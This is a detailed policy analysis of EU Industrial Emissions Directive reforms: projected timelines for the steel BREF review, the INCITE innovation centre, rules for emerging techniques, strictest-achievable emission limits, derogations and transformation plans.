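
Under the 2012 timetable, the kick-off meeting would have ended five months after the call, in early August. The bureau had not announced a meeting by 22 November. When existing steelworks must comply depends on how fast the rest of the review goes, and the table gives projected dates for three speeds. In each case the forum takes its full six months, the remaining steps take seven months as they did for foundries, and plants get the usual four years to comply.

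| Speed of the review | Final meeting | Publication | Existing plants comply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 timetable, one draft, 25 months from the call | April 2028 | May 2029 | May 2033 |
| Exactly four years from the call | March 2030 | April 2031 | April 2035 |
| As slow as ceramics, from a kick-off in December 2026 | December 2031 | January 2033 | January 2037 |

The group can no longer match the 2012 timetable unless it makes up the months it has lost. The middle row assumes that the Commission meets every deadline in Article 13. Its date is about a year later than four years of review plus four of compliance would give, because it also includes the forum's six months and the steps for which the law sets no limit. If the four years of review must include the forum's opinion, the date is earlier, in October 2034.

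Plants that are rebuilding completely may get more time to comply. The German government's draft law, for example, would give existing plants up to eight years if a sound transformation plan justifies it, according to *Industrial Emissions Directive 2.0* (Tavakoli, 2026). On the middle projection, that would put the deadline in 2039.

The bureau proposed to collect measurements from 2024, 2025 and 2026, which would be eight to eleven years old by April 2035. A steel review that met every new deadline would therefore have a revision lag of eight to eleven years, compared with the EEB's past average of 12.2 years and the five to six years that the 2012 plan implied. The deadlines would prevent the worst cases, such as a review that takes eight or nine years, but would leave the usual lag about the same.

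The EEB would like the review to use newer data for direct reduction plants, which turn ore into iron with natural gas or hydrogen and need no blast furnace. Several European companies are building such plants, and the EEB expects at least two to be running in the EU by mid-2027, too late for the bureau's reference years. It suggests adding 2027 and 2028 for these plants, accepting a single year of measurements, and leaving their chapter until last while the group works on blast furnaces and electric furnaces. This is a sensible way to fit new technology into a four-year review, but the most novel chapter would have the least data and the least time for argument.

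The EEB's other requests could lengthen the review. It wants reference plants to perform at least as well as the midpoint of the existing ranges (about 8 milligrams of dust for a sinter plant with a bag filter), and it wants data from Chinese plants that meet that country's ultra-low emission standard. The bureau had proposed using "well-performing" plants as references and, outside the EU, only some direct reduction plants. The EEB also wants the new conclusions to declare coke ovens and blast furnaces obsolete and to set terms for closing them. Steelmakers that still depend on blast furnaces will oppose this, and the working group seeks consensus.

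The outcome may hardly matter for some sites. The EEB expects blast furnaces, sinter plants or coke ovens at Salzgitter, Dunkirk, Thyssenkrupp and in the Saarland to close by the mid-2030s under state aid decisions for steelmaking there. National authorities can act sooner. The Dutch authority has begun procedures to withdraw the permits of two coke oven plants at Tata Steel's works in IJmuiden because of their emissions. If an authority does not act, a sinter plant that closes in 2034 could operate under the 2012 limits until then.

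## The innovation centre INCITE and the use of emerging techniques

BAT-AELs come from plants already in normal operation, so a BREF reflects past practice even when the working group finishes it on time. In 2024 the EU kept the requirement to base the levels on such plants, but it set up INCITE to follow new techniques between reviews and allowed permit authorities to give more time to operators who try them.

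### Emerging techniques under the 2010 directive

In EU law, an emerging technique is a novel one that, if commercially developed, could protect health and the environment better than existing BAT, or equally well at lower cost. Under the 2010 directive, BREFs listed such techniques, but the lists had no direct effect on permits. Member states had to encourage the use of these techniques "where appropriate", and an authority could relax a plant's limits for up to nine months in total to allow a test.

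The steel BREF of 2013 lists 22 emerging techniques. In its 2026 survey, the Seville bureau asked the working group which of these to delete, which are still emerging and which may now be BAT. The EEB gave reasons for its view on six. It wrote that steelmakers do not use top gas recycling, in which a blast furnace reuses its own waste gas, because of the economics and the limited climate benefit, and that carbon capture on blast furnaces "has not progressed at all". The EEB wants blast furnaces closed, so it had a motive to judge both techniques harshly, but it is easy to check whether any plant uses them. A permit officer who consulted the list in 2025 would have found both still on it, with no indication that they had stalled.

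### What INCITE does

Article 27a of the amended directive obliges the Commission to run an Innovation Centre for Industrial Transformation and Emissions (INCITE). According to Agence Europe's *INCITE, European Commission welcomes new centre*, the Commission opened it in Seville on 21 June 2024, six weeks before the amended directive came into force. INCITE collects information on new techniques, assesses how mature they are and how well they perform, and publishes its findings. Member states, research institutes, industry, farmers, technology suppliers and NGOs assist it.

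INCITE's public platform followed in October 2024. It covers every sector under the IED but started with energy-intensive ones such as steel, cement and chemicals, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *New Commission tool will help deploy innovative technologies to reduce industrial pollution*. The European Office of Cyprus' *INCITE platform out for submission of clean technologies* reports that the platform launched with about 20 technologies as illustrations.

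Companies and research institutes add techniques through an online form. According to *INCITE för forskningsinstitut* (2025), a presentation by the Swedish metals research institute Swerim, a technique must perform better environmentally than established ones, or equally well at lower cost, and must have reached at least technology readiness level (TRL) 6. Only the INCITE team sees information that applicants mark as confidential.

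INCITE then assesses the technique's maturity, environmental performance, cost-effectiveness and cross-media effects, which occur when a technique cuts one kind of pollution but adds to another. A wet scrubber, for example, moves pollutants from the air into waste water. The team also holds workshops with industry, authorities and NGOs, and visits the first plants of their kind.

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from 1 (basic principle) to 9 (proven in operation). A technique reaches level 6 when developers have demonstrated it in a relevant industrial environment, and level 7 when a prototype has run in an operational one. The European Union set the minimum for INCITE at "TRL 6-7" in the directive's preamble, and Swerim tells research institutes that 6 is enough.

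The threshold keeps out laboratory processes, but it is less strict than it appears. For a process that reduces iron ore with hydrogen plasma, INCITE gives an expected level of TRL 7 and an end date of December 2027. Those entries don't show which level the process has reached.

The Commission must take INCITE's findings into account when it prepares the work programme, which determines the BREFs it will review next, and when it reviews each BREF. It does not have to follow a finding, but would presumably have to explain why it ignored one.

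### What INCITE had published by late 2026

INCITE published its first annual report on 1 June 2026. Its project leader, Eric Aries, had expected it in December 2025, according to his September 2024 slides, *INCITE*. *Technical Report on Innovative Techniques* (Aries, Fereres and colleagues, 2026) maps 563 demonstrator projects that INCITE had identified between 2020 and 2025. About a third were at TRL 7 and 28% at TRL 9. Decarbonisation was an aim of 71% of the projects, reducing pollution was an aim of 42%, and circularity, such as turning waste into raw material, was an aim of 30%.

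The 28% of projects at TRL 9, almost 160, have already worked in practice. That does not make them BAT, because success at a single plant does not necessarily show that ordinary operators could afford the process.

More than 70% of the projects received EU funding. Aries and colleagues attribute this to strict reporting rules for such projects, and note that private and national investments are harder to see. For example, a supplier who develops a better dust filter with private money has no duty to report it. The map therefore reflects EU funding choices as well as industrial innovation, which may partly explain the large share of climate projects.

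INCITE looked most closely at steel and at the combined sector of cement, lime and magnesium oxide. *Innovative techniques* (2026), an article by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons, including that these sectors emit a great deal and that their rules, from 2012 and 2013, were due for revision. INCITE was therefore following the review calendar. The directive also envisages INCITE's findings helping to set that calendar, and Aries's slides listed recommendations on which BREFs to review first among the contents of the annual report. That had not happened by early 2026, when the work programme still depended on how old the documents were, according to *Best Practice* (Jarnerud Örell, Sundberg and Blixt, 2026). The report also describes a one-year project, run by Swerim with Swedish companies and trade associations, to bring Swedish techniques to INCITE's attention.

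The Commission must also adopt an implementing decision that sets out detailed working rules for INCITE, but Article 27a sets no deadline for it. Aries expected the decision in 2026, and according to Jarnerud Örell and colleagues it was still pending at the start of that year. By then, INCITE had been working without these rules for about 18 months.

No published BREF yet contains anything from INCITE. The forum gave its opinion on the most recent BAT conclusions, for smitheries and foundries, before INCITE opened. The first test will be the steel review, which began in March 2026. In May, Aries, Retsoulis and Gonzalez Cuenca (2026) assessed 30 new steelmaking techniques for that review and proposed that the working group consider 18 of them.

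The bureau took up the proposal in its survey of the working group and suggested including the innovative techniques from INCITE's report and collecting data on them throughout the review, as soon as figures become available. Given the six-month cut-off in the 2012 guidance, this would be a considerable change for the newest techniques.

The bureau also proposed to cover electric smelting furnaces, which melt iron from a direct reduction plant so that a steelworks can keep using its existing oxygen converters. It based the proposal on INCITE's findings, which indicated that one major EU plant would introduce such a furnace during the review. This is the clearest case so far of an INCITE finding changing a draft plan, though the working group still has to agree to the proposal at the kick-off meeting.

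### More time in the permit

The EU added two provisions for operators who want to use a technique before it becomes BAT. Both are optional for the permit authority.

Under Article 27b, the authority may suspend for up to 30 months in total the BAT-based emission limits, the binding ranges for things like water use, and the general duty to apply BAT while an operator tests an emerging technique. At the end, the operator must either stop the test or bring the plant's emissions down to at least the BAT-AELs. Rules on local air and water quality continue to apply. For example, a sinter plant with a bag filter could exceed 15 milligrams of dust per cubic metre while its owner adjusts a new filter, provided the local air stays within EU standards.

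The old nine-month limit was too short to include both a winter and a summer after the equipment had been set up. Thirty months is a clear improvement, though developing an entirely new process can take far longer. INCITE dates one hydrogen ironmaking project, Hy4Smelt in Austria, from June 2021 to September 2029. The project's demonstration plant is designed to make three tonnes of hot metal an hour, just above the IED's 2.5-tonne permit threshold for ironmaking. However, such a plant can stay within the ordinary limits for much of its life and needs Article 27b only when it can't.

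Article 27c covers the permanent use of emerging techniques. BAT conclusions may now include emission levels associated with an emerging technique, meaning the range plants reach with it in normal operation. The authority may then give an existing plant six years from the publication of the conclusions to reach those levels, instead of the usual four years to reach the BAT-AELs.

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off for the authority. Suppose new steel conclusions come out in April 2031, lower the top of the range for sinter dust from 15 to 10 milligrams, and associate an emerging filter with a level of 3. An operator on the ordinary schedule emits 15 until April 2035, then 10. An operator under Article 27c emits 15 until April 2037, then 3. The Article 27c plant emits 5 milligrams more for two years, then 7 less for as long as it runs. With equal gas flows, it would offset the extra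 dust in about 17 months, by September 2038.

The calculation assumes that the filter works. If it fails in 2037, the area will have had two more years of dust and the operator will still have to find a way to meet the ordinary limit. Article 27c has no fallback for that case, so a careful authority would have to write one into the permit.

It is also unclear how working groups will derive these levels. An emerging technique is one that industry has not yet developed commercially, but a range "under normal operating conditions" requires data from normal operation. Data from one or two plants would show little more than how those plants behave. If a group waits for more plants, the technique may no longer be emerging by the time the conclusions appear.

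Nobody has been able to try this yet, because the first conclusions drafted under the amended directive, those for ceramics, are unlikely to come out before 2027.

### Hydrogen steelmaking from pilot plant to permit

A blast furnace uses coke to remove the oxygen from iron ore, which produces carbon dioxide. In direct reduction, a hot gas removes the oxygen without melting the ore, and an electric furnace then melts the resulting "sponge iron". The gas usually comes from natural gas. Using pure hydrogen instead produces water vapour rather than carbon dioxide.

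The Swedish steelmaker SSAB, mining company LKAB and power company Vattenfall developed a hydrogen version called HYBRIT and tested it in a semi-industrial pilot plant in Luleå. By early 2026 they had spent more than five years on research and trials, according to an SSAB manager quoted by Jarnerud Örell and colleagues. In September 2024, INCITE staff visited the pilot and Stegra, a company preparing a full-size hydrogen steelworks in Boden. HYBRIT's developers presented their work at INCITE's steel workshop in Seville in May 2025.

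On the platform, INCITE lists a competing process called Energiron, from the suppliers Tenova and Danieli, as operational and at TRL 8. The attached description, dated February 2026, lists the main obstacles as the supply and cost of green hydrogen, infrastructure, and fitting the process into existing steelworks. However, the entry gives one TRL for operation with either natural gas or hydrogen, although steelmakers have much more experience with gas. ArcelorMittal already runs a gas-based plant in Hamburg, which the EEB offers as a source of data because authorities have its measurements of dust, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. The EEB therefore wants the BREF to distinguish between gas, hydrogen and plants that can switch between them.

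According to EU-BRITE, the 2013 BREF covers ironmaking mainly by the blast furnace route. The bureau now proposes new sections on direct reduction. The directive's list of regulated activities also fits direct reduction poorly, because it refers to the production of "pig iron or steel". The EEB suggests deleting the word "pig" and expects the EU to address this through a separate change to the law.

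The table shows the path of the technique. The dates from 2031 onward come from the previous section's projection for a steel review that meets every deadline.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| INCITE visits the HYBRIT pilot and Stegra | September 2024 |
| INCITE's steel workshop | May 2025 |
| Description of Energiron on the platform | February 2026 |
| INCITE's report for the steel review | May 2026 |
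| Two direct reduction plants running in the EU, as the EEB expects | by mid-2027 |
| Working group drafts conclusions on direct reduction, as the EEB proposes | from 2028 |
| Commission publishes the steel conclusions | April 2031 |
| Existing plants must meet the BAT-AELs | April 2035 |
| Existing plants with limits under Article 27c must meet them | April 2037 |

Much of the investment will come before the BAT conclusions. In their steel report, Aries and colleagues count eight plants as confirmed for 2026 to 2030, with a combined capacity of about 17 million tonnes of direct reduced iron a year. All eight would need permits before the conclusions are published, so each authority has to decide for itself what BAT is for direct reduction. The working group will then learn from these plants without having had a part in their permits. Once the conclusions are published, the plants will count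 as existing ones and have four years to adapt, which for some means adapting as little as five years after starting up.

Permitting can be difficult even for a technique that works. The Swedish company GreenIron uses hydrogen to recover metal from mining and industrial waste, and INCITE puts its process at TRL 8, with a plant under construction. According to the platform entry, permitting can be a problem because authorities may class the process as either iron and steel production or waste recycling. A short note from INCITE on which rules apply would help the next authority that receives such an application, years before a BREF could.

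Hydrogen's main advantage is its lower carbon dioxide emissions, but under Article 9(1) of the IED, permits generally can't limit the direct greenhouse gas emissions of plants in the EU's carbon market, which includes large steelworks. An Article 27c limit for a hydrogen plant would therefore cover pollutants such as dust and nitrogen oxides, where its advantage over other new plants may be small. The EEB nonetheless wants the conclusions to include greenhouse gas levels per tonne of product.

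### How much a finding can change

INCITE monitors new techniques continuously, but nobody has to act on what it finds. The directive only requires member states to encourage emerging techniques, including those in INCITE's findings, "where appropriate". The working group decides what goes into the BAT conclusions, and an authority can refuse an operator who asks for a longer test or a later deadline. Refusing is also easier for officials, because few people will complain about a test that never took place, whereas an authority that allows one is responsible for any extra pollution and has to assess a technique it may never have seen before.

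There are good reasons not to give INCITE's findings legal force. Many of its techniques come from companies that want to sell them, and Jarnerud Örell and colleagues point out that permit requirements for about 75,000 installations could bring suppliers new customers. If an emission level rested on one demonstration plant and its supplier's figures, operators could reasonably object. The working group lets them do so before the level becomes law.

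The information INCITE receives also depends on who has the time and money to provide it. At the steel workshop, a third of the speakers came from Swedish organisations, thanks to the project that Jarnerud Örell and colleagues describe. At the cement workshop later that year, no Swedish speaker took part. The project's staff found that identifying suitable techniques in funding agencies' records was laborious, that many companies worried about confidentiality and data security, and that announcements to the IED forum did not reach most technology suppliers. The project's funding ended in December 2025. Jarnerud Örell and colleagues recommend permanent national networks. Their own organisations would benefit from such networks, but the contrast between the two workshops supports the recommendation.

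Early findings could still make a large difference to later reviews. Working groups used to start from their members' wishes, so a technique with no supporter in the group could easily go unmentioned. The steel group will start with 18 techniques whose maturity and costs INCITE has already examined. This should save some time in the first year, although the group will have more techniques to discuss. Direct reduction would probably have been on the agenda anyway, since companies were already building the plants and the EEB was pressing for it. INCITE's contribution is likely to be greater for less prominent techniques, such as electric smelting furnaces.

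The larger time saving comes from not missing a review. If a group learns of a technique in time for a review and finds it to be BAT, the technique can shape conclusions published in April 2031, which existing steelworks would have to meet by April 2035. If the group overlooks it, the next conclusions would come out in 2039 on an eight-year cycle, and existing works would have until 2043 to comply.

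## Emission limits at the strictest achievable level

A working group takes years to revise a BAT-AEL range, but a permit authority can change a plant's limit within that range whenever it reconsiders the permit. Before 2024, EU law let authorities choose the value, and most chose the laxest. Under the amended directive, they must look for the strictest limit each plant can meet, so an old BREF could lead to lower emissions without any new data. For most existing plants, this duty will start only in the 2030s.

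### Why most limits were at the lax end

BAT-AELs are ranges because plants differ. According to the preamble to the 2024 directive, some techniques do not suit some plants, and a combination may work better for one pollutant than for another. A range therefore describes a sector and does not establish what a particular plant can achieve.

Under the 2010 wording, authorities had to set limits that kept emissions from exceeding the BAT-associated emission levels (BAT-AELs) in normal operation, as summarised in the first recital of the European Commission's *best available techniques (BAT) conclusions* (2021) for large combustion plants. A limit at the top of the range met this duty for any plant, even one that could easily emit half as much, so authorities did not have to find out how low each plant's emissions could go.

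Between 75% and 85% of the limits in permits were at or above the upper end of the range, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal to amend the directive. The figure comes from a draft report by the consultancy Eunomia, which had analysed permits in several sectors. It is rough because permits were hard to obtain and authorities had drafted them in very different ways. Some of the limits above the range were presumably lawful, because the authority had granted an exemption or still had time to update the permit.

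Differences between plants do not easily explain even a rough figure of this size, because limits fitted to what each plant could do would be spread across the ranges. The Commission's staff blamed "excessive flexibilities" in the directive and accepted that authorities could use them and still comply with its letter. Officials also had a practical reason to choose the top value, since no operator would appeal against it and they could set it without studying the plant.

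A plant can emit less than a lax limit allows. Reported industrial emissions of sulphur oxides and coarse dust fell by half in the EU between 2010 and 2019, although most limits were probably lax for much of that time. Operators often keep a margin below the limit, and emissions also fall when old plants close. But under a lax limit, an operator can let a filter deteriorate, and a competitor with a worse filter has no reason to replace it. The EU therefore argues in the preamble that the old practice "discourages frontrunners".

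Two plants with identical limits could also face different requirements in practice, because national authorities treated measurement uncertainty differently when they checked compliance. The European Commission found that this could change a plant's emissions by 25% or more. The 2024 directive caps the correction for measurement uncertainty at the uncertainty of the measuring method, and gave the Commission until 1 September 2026 to adopt a common method for checking compliance.

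### What the operator and the authority must do

Under the new Article 15(3), the operator assesses the entire BAT-AEL range for its plant. It has to analyse whether the plant could meet the strictest end of the range and show the best overall performance the plant can reach by applying BAT as described in the BAT conclusions. It can take cross-media effects into account, such as the extra electricity fans need to push gas through a denser filter. The authority then sets the strictest limit the plant can achieve.

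An authority that wanted a strict limit used to have to defend it against the operator. The operator now has to justify any limit above the strictest end of the range by demonstrating that BAT "only allows" the plant to meet a laxer one, in the words of the preamble.

The authority may express the limit over the same averaging period as the BAT-AEL or a shorter one. If it uses different values, periods or reference conditions, such as a monthly average where the BAT-AEL is daily, it must check the monitoring results at least once a year to make sure the plant has stayed within the BAT-AELs.

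The assessment's weakness is that the operator writes it. The operator knows its plant far better than the official does, and benefits from understating what the plant can achieve. The EU partly checks this by requiring authorities to explain publicly how they set the limits in each permit and to post online the monitoring results they hold. If an operator claims that 12 milligrams of dust is the lowest its sinter plant can achieve, an environmental group can look up whether the plant has been emitting 6.

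Tying a limit to what a plant can achieve could leave a better operator with less room for error and no reward for its investment. An operator with an excellent filter can hardly deny that it can meet a limit of 3 milligrams, while a competitor with a mediocre one may persuade the authority to accept 12. In principle, Article 15(3) avoids this, because the test is what the plant could achieve by applying BAT, whatever equipment it has now. But the most convincing evidence of what a plant can do is its current performance, so much depends on whether officials are willing to challenge the operator with the mediocre filter.

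Member states may replace individual permit conditions with general binding rules for whole categories of plants. The member state then analyses whether the strictest end of the range is feasible and sets the strictest achievable limits for each category of plants with similar characteristics. This saves the authorities from examining hundreds of separate assessments, but the limits depend on how the member state draws the categories. If one category covers both a modern sinter plant and a cramped one from the 1960s, the limit will be either too easy for the modern plant or unachievable for the old one.

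According to the preamble, future BAT conclusions should also describe the circumstances in which plants can reach the lower part of a range. This would help officials and legislators, who otherwise have to rely largely on the operator's account.

### The argument over "achievable"

The Commission's original proposal was stricter. According to the coal industry association EURACOAL (2022), it would have required authorities to set limits at the strictest end of the range and allowed anything laxer only as an exceptional derogation. EURACOAL warned that this would burden many operators and speed up the loss of industry. The EEB (2022), a network of environmental groups, asked the EU to restrict the flexibility that, in its view, member states were abusing to avoid enforcing EU standards properly.

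The final text is a compromise. Authorities must start from the strictest end of the range, but the word "achievable" allows them to set a less strict limit, and the preamble states that the derogation procedure does not apply to limits within the range.

EURACOAL also objected that when working groups agreed on the existing ranges, nobody expected the strictest end to matter so much. A trade association could accept a very low figure at the bottom of a range as long as its members would only have to meet the top one. If it had known that authorities would start from the bottom, it would have contested that figure too. This is a fair point about documents agreed before 2024, though the long transition period addresses much of it. The EU may not have considered the effect on future documents. Working groups will now argue about both ends of every range, which could make reviews longer and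 the lower ends less ambitious.

Since 2024, some engine and turbine makers have tried to influence how governments read the word. Three of their associations, EUGINE, EUTurbines and EUROMOT (2024), issued a short paper that emphasised "the entire range". In January 2025, EUGINE's *Implementing IED 2.0* (2025) argued that authorities need not impose the lowest levels, only "the most achievable ones", taking account of technical and economic feasibility.

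The lowest level is not automatic, but the "most achievable" limit would be the easiest one to meet, which is close to the practice the EU wanted to end. The role of costs is less clear, because Article 15(3) refers to "feasibility" without saying whether it includes the expense to an individual operator. Techniques count as BAT only if a sector can afford them, and a separate derogation procedure deals with the cost to a single plant. An operator could therefore find it hard to argue that a level within the range is unachievable just because it is expensive, though courts may eventually have to decide.

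The cost to industry as a whole looks modest next to the expected benefits. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) estimates that the main measure in its package on effectiveness would bring health benefits of €860 million to €2.8 billion a year and cost businesses about €210 million a year. The summary doesn't name the measure, but the figures very probably refer to this rule, because the package's first aim is to make limits deliver the reductions that BAT allows. The estimates are for the proposal, which was stricter than the adopted version, so the actual costs and benefits should be smaller. The EU-wide total could still include serious costs for a few sectors, and a coal association has reason to expect its members to be among them.

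### Exemptions above the range

An authority that wants to set a limit above the BAT-AELs still needs a derogation, now under Article 15(5). The basic test of disproportionate costs dates from 2010, but the EU has since tightened the conditions in several ways.

- The operator must assess how the derogation would affect pollutant concentrations in the surrounding air or water.
- The authority must refuse if the derogation could put an environmental quality standard at risk.
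- The authority must reassess the derogation every four years, or earlier if it reconsiders the whole permit.

The Commission must also adopt a standard method for comparing costs and benefits, but the EU set no deadline. The preamble mentions methods that put a monetary value on a statistical life or a year of life. A common method would make it harder for one country to find costs disproportionate when a neighbour with a similar plant does not.

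Before this change, a derogation could last as long as the conclusions behind it, so a slow review also prolonged derogations. Derogations granted before 1 July 2026 remain valid only until the authority reassesses them, which it must do by 1 July 2030. Authorities will therefore often reassess a plant's derogation years before the strictest achievable limit applies to that plant.

The EU added a separate derogation for crises such as a severe shortage of energy or essential materials. It lasts up to three months and can be extended once, by up to three more. The Commission can object to it.

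### A sinter plant under both rules

The 2012 steel conclusions show how much the new rule could reduce emissions using an old document. If a sinter plant releases a million cubic metres of waste gas an hour and runs for 8,000 hours a year, each milligram per cubic metre in its limit allows it to emit 8 tonnes of the pollutant a year. The table compares a limit at the top of the range with one that the operator's assessment might support. The ranges are real, but the gas flow and the new limits are assumptions.

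| Pollutant and technique | Range (mg per m³) | Old practice | New rule | Less pollution allowed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust, bag filter | below 1 to 15 | 15 | 5 | 80 tonnes |
| Dust, advanced electrostatic precipitator | below 20 to 40 | 40 | 25 | 120 tonnes |
| Sulphur oxides, commonly used techniques | below 350 to 500 | 500 | 350 | 1,200 tonnes |

With a bag filter, the plant's permitted dust would fall from 120 tonnes a year to 40. The real reduction would be smaller if the plant already emitted less than its old limit. The operator would want a limit somewhat above its average emissions, because dust varies from day to day and the limit applies to each daily average.

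The authority could make this change without a new questionnaire or a meeting in Seville. The range would still come from measurements taken before September 2011, but the operator's assessment would describe the plant as it is now. The revision lag would be the same, but the old document would have more effect until it was revised.

Wet desulphurisation and the activated carbon process can bring a sinter plant's sulphur emissions below 100 milligrams, which would save at least 3,200 tonnes a year compared with a limit of 500. If the authority works from the range for commonly used techniques, the new rule can save only 1,200 of those tonnes. An ambitious official might argue that "the entire range" includes the level below 100, but the operator would answer that the 2012 conclusions do not expect an ordinary sinter plant to use either process.

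Where the local air would otherwise fail EU standards, the authority must go beyond BAT, and since 2024 it must also assess how its stricter conditions affect local concentrations. The preamble lists caps on the total load of a pollutant and limits on a plant's operation or capacity as possible measures. Elsewhere, stricter limits are optional, as are any levels for emerging techniques that new conclusions may add. Applying an old range strictly will therefore bring lagging plants closer to the best plants of the past, but gains from newer processes still depend on a review or on an authority willing to go further.

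### When the rule reaches existing plants

Under Article 3 of the 2024 directive, the new Article 15(3) applies to existing plants in sectors that the IED already covered from the earliest of three dates:

- when the authority updates the permit within four years of new BAT conclusions for the plant's main activity, if the Commission published them after 1 July 2026;
- when the authority updates the permit under Article 21(5), because of serious pollution, a safety problem or an environmental quality standard;
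- 1 September 2036.

Until then, the plant has to comply only with the old rules. The strictest-level requirement could have tightened limits under the old documents during a slow review, but in most cases it takes effect only after the review is finished. The table shows the effect on four sectors, using the projected dates for steel and ceramics and assuming that the other two documents are revised after exactly eight years.

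| Sector | Conclusions in force | Next conclusions | New rule applies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramics | none with binding levels | about March 2027 | March 2031 |
| Rolling and coating of steel | November 2022 | November 2030 | November 2034 |
| Steel | March 2012 | April 2031 | April 2035 |
| Smitheries and foundries | December 2024 | December 2032 | 1 September 2036 |

The delay is worst for foundries because the Commission published their BAT conclusions after the amended directive came into force but before July 2026, so they don't trigger the new rule. Authorities have until December 2028 to update foundry permits, and can still set every limit at the least strict end of the range.

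Many sectors will probably come under the rule only on the final date, in September 2036. The rule would apply to a sector earlier only if the Commission published new conclusions for it before September 2032. At its past rate of about two sets a year, the Commission would publish around a dozen by then, several of them for sectors that have none with binding levels today. Most of the 22 sets now in force would not have been replaced. In 2036, authorities would have to apply the new rule to ranges that working groups agreed on under the old one. EURACOAL's objection would then apply in full, though operators will have had twelve years' notice.

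Rebuilding a plant does not necessarily make the strictest-level requirement apply sooner. A permit update for a substantial change makes several other parts of the 2024 reform apply, including the tighter derogation rules, but the paragraph on Article 15(3) does not list such an update as a trigger. On that wording, an operator could greatly expand an old steelworks in 2028 and keep a limit at the lax end of the range.

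It is also unclear when the strictest achievable limit applies to an entirely new plant in an old sector, such as the direct reduction plants due before 2030. If the transitional rule covers only installations that existed in August 2024, a new plant must meet the limit from its first day. But the rule also mentions permits "granted after" new conclusions, which suggests that the limit does not apply to new plants until then either. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2025), a draft list of corrections from December 2025, replaces "the directive" in the rule with "Directive 2010/75/EU" but does not resolve the ambiguity.

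An authority can already ask an operator for a feasibility analysis and set a stricter limit based on it. Until the new rule applies, however, the authority must itself justify the strict limit.

### National law and the December 2025 proposal

Member states had to write the amended directive into national law by 1 July 2026 and send the texts to the Commission. It is uncertain how many did so on time. Germany's law was still a draft when Tavakoli described it in 2026.

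Article 15(3) applies to hardly any existing plants yet, so a delay of a year or so in passing national law would make little difference to most of them. The exceptions are plants whose permits the authority reopens because of pollution, safety or a quality standard. But a directive can't impose duties on a company until national law does, so in a country that hasn't passed the new law, even these operators could insist on the old rules.

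Three other changes had no transition period and would have required authorities to start revising all permits in July 2026. They concern hazardous substances, soil and groundwater monitoring, and laboratory quality control. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) included a phased start for all three as part of a package to reduce administrative work. The Commission did not include Article 15(3) in its list of changes, and it described further modifications as "entirely outside of the scope and aims" of the proposal.

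The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) dates from 24 June 2026, one week before the deadline for national laws. Governments were therefore still negotiating parts of the directive as the deadline to transpose it approached. An understaffed ministry could understandably wait for the outcome, but the proposal gave no reason to delay the rules on emission limits.

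## Transformation plans and the proposal to drop them

Even a strictly applied BAT-AEL is based on techniques that other plants already use. In 2024 the EU therefore also required operators to publish a transformation plan, an indicative account of how their plant will change between 2030 and 2050. In December 2025, four and a half years before the first plans were due, the Commission proposed abolishing them but keeping a related provision that gives operators up to eight years to meet new limits if they rebuild their plants.

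### Who has to write a plan

Article 27d of the amended directive sets two deadlines for transformation plans. Energy-intensive plants, which include power stations, refineries and plants in the metals, minerals (such as cement and glass), chemicals, and pulp and paper sectors, must have a plan by 30 June 2030. Other sectors, such as textiles, tanneries and waste treatment, need one when the authority reconsiders their permits following BAT conclusions published after 1 January 2030. If new textile conclusions came out in 2031, for example, textile mills would have until 2035.

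The plan must explain how the operator will transform the plant to contribute to a clean, circular and climate-neutral economy by 2050. Article 27d doesn't set an emission level, a technique or an amount to invest. The European Union left the details to a delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. The Commission had until 30 June 2026 to adopt it and must review it by the end of 2034.

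A company can write one plan for all its plants in a country and can refer to documents it has already produced under other EU laws. The plan forms part of the plant's environmental management system (EMS), the objectives, indicators and procedures an operator uses to manage its environmental effects.

An external auditor hired by the operator must assess the plan within a year, which for the energy-intensive plants means by 30 June 2031. According to the preamble, the auditor checks that the plan contains the minimum information. Nobody has to judge whether it is realistic or would be enough to reach the 2050 goal. The operator then publishes the plan, any updates and the auditor's assessment online, and may black out business secrets.

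The law requires operators to publish a plan but not to follow it. A steelmaker could announce that it will close its sinter plant in 2036 and still run it in 2045, as long as it stays within its permit. Residents, investors and the authority could at least question the steelmaker about its plan.

### Planning ahead of the documents

A BREF lets operators see only a few years ahead. If a steel review meets every deadline, steelmakers are projected to learn in 2031 what limits they must meet in 2035. A company that renews a blast furnace in 2030 will want to use it well beyond 2035. The transformation plan requires the company to think about 2050 before it spends the money, and to consider techniques that no BREF covers yet.

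This would not shorten the revision lag, because the limits would still come from the same measurements and apply on the same dates. The plan would help only if it changed an operator's investments or if other people used the information. A permit officer who knows that a sinter plant will close in 2036 can better judge whether to require a new filter in 2035. INCITE and the working groups could learn from several hundred plans which techniques companies intend to buy, although Article 27d does not require anyone to collect or compare the plans.

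The plans could fall due before new conclusions exist to guide them. The table compares the dates for ceramics and for the three projected speeds of the steel review. Its last column gives the latest date for plants that rebuild under Article 27e.

| Review | Plan due | New conclusions | Ordinary deadline | Latest deadline under Article 27e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramics | June 2030 | March 2027 | March 2031 | March 2035 |
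| Steel, on the 2012 timetable | June 2030 | May 2029 | May 2033 | May 2037 |
| Steel, in exactly four years | June 2030 | April 2031 | April 2035 | April 2039 |
| Steel, as slow as ceramics | June 2030 | January 2033 | January 2037 | January 2041 |

In the four-year case, the steel working group would hold its final meeting in March 2030. Steelmakers finishing their plans would know what the experts had agreed, but the conclusions would not become law for another ten months. In the slowest case, steelmakers would be writing their plans two and a half years before the conclusions.

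According to the preamble, the conclusions should identify techniques that operators can use to transform their plants. A large steelmaker probably doesn't need this help, since it has its own engineers and can read INCITE's assessments, but a small foundry or glassworks may have few other sources of guidance. An early plan is still better than none because operators can update it, though the first round would probably be vague.

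### Eight years for a rebuilt plant

Article 27e lets an authority extend the period for meeting new permit conditions from four years to up to eight if the operator carries out a "deep industrial transformation". The directive defines this as a major change in the design or technology of all or part of a plant, or replacing the plant with a new one. The change must allow "an extremely substantial reduction" of greenhouse gas emissions and perform at least as well on other pollution as the techniques in the BAT conclusions.

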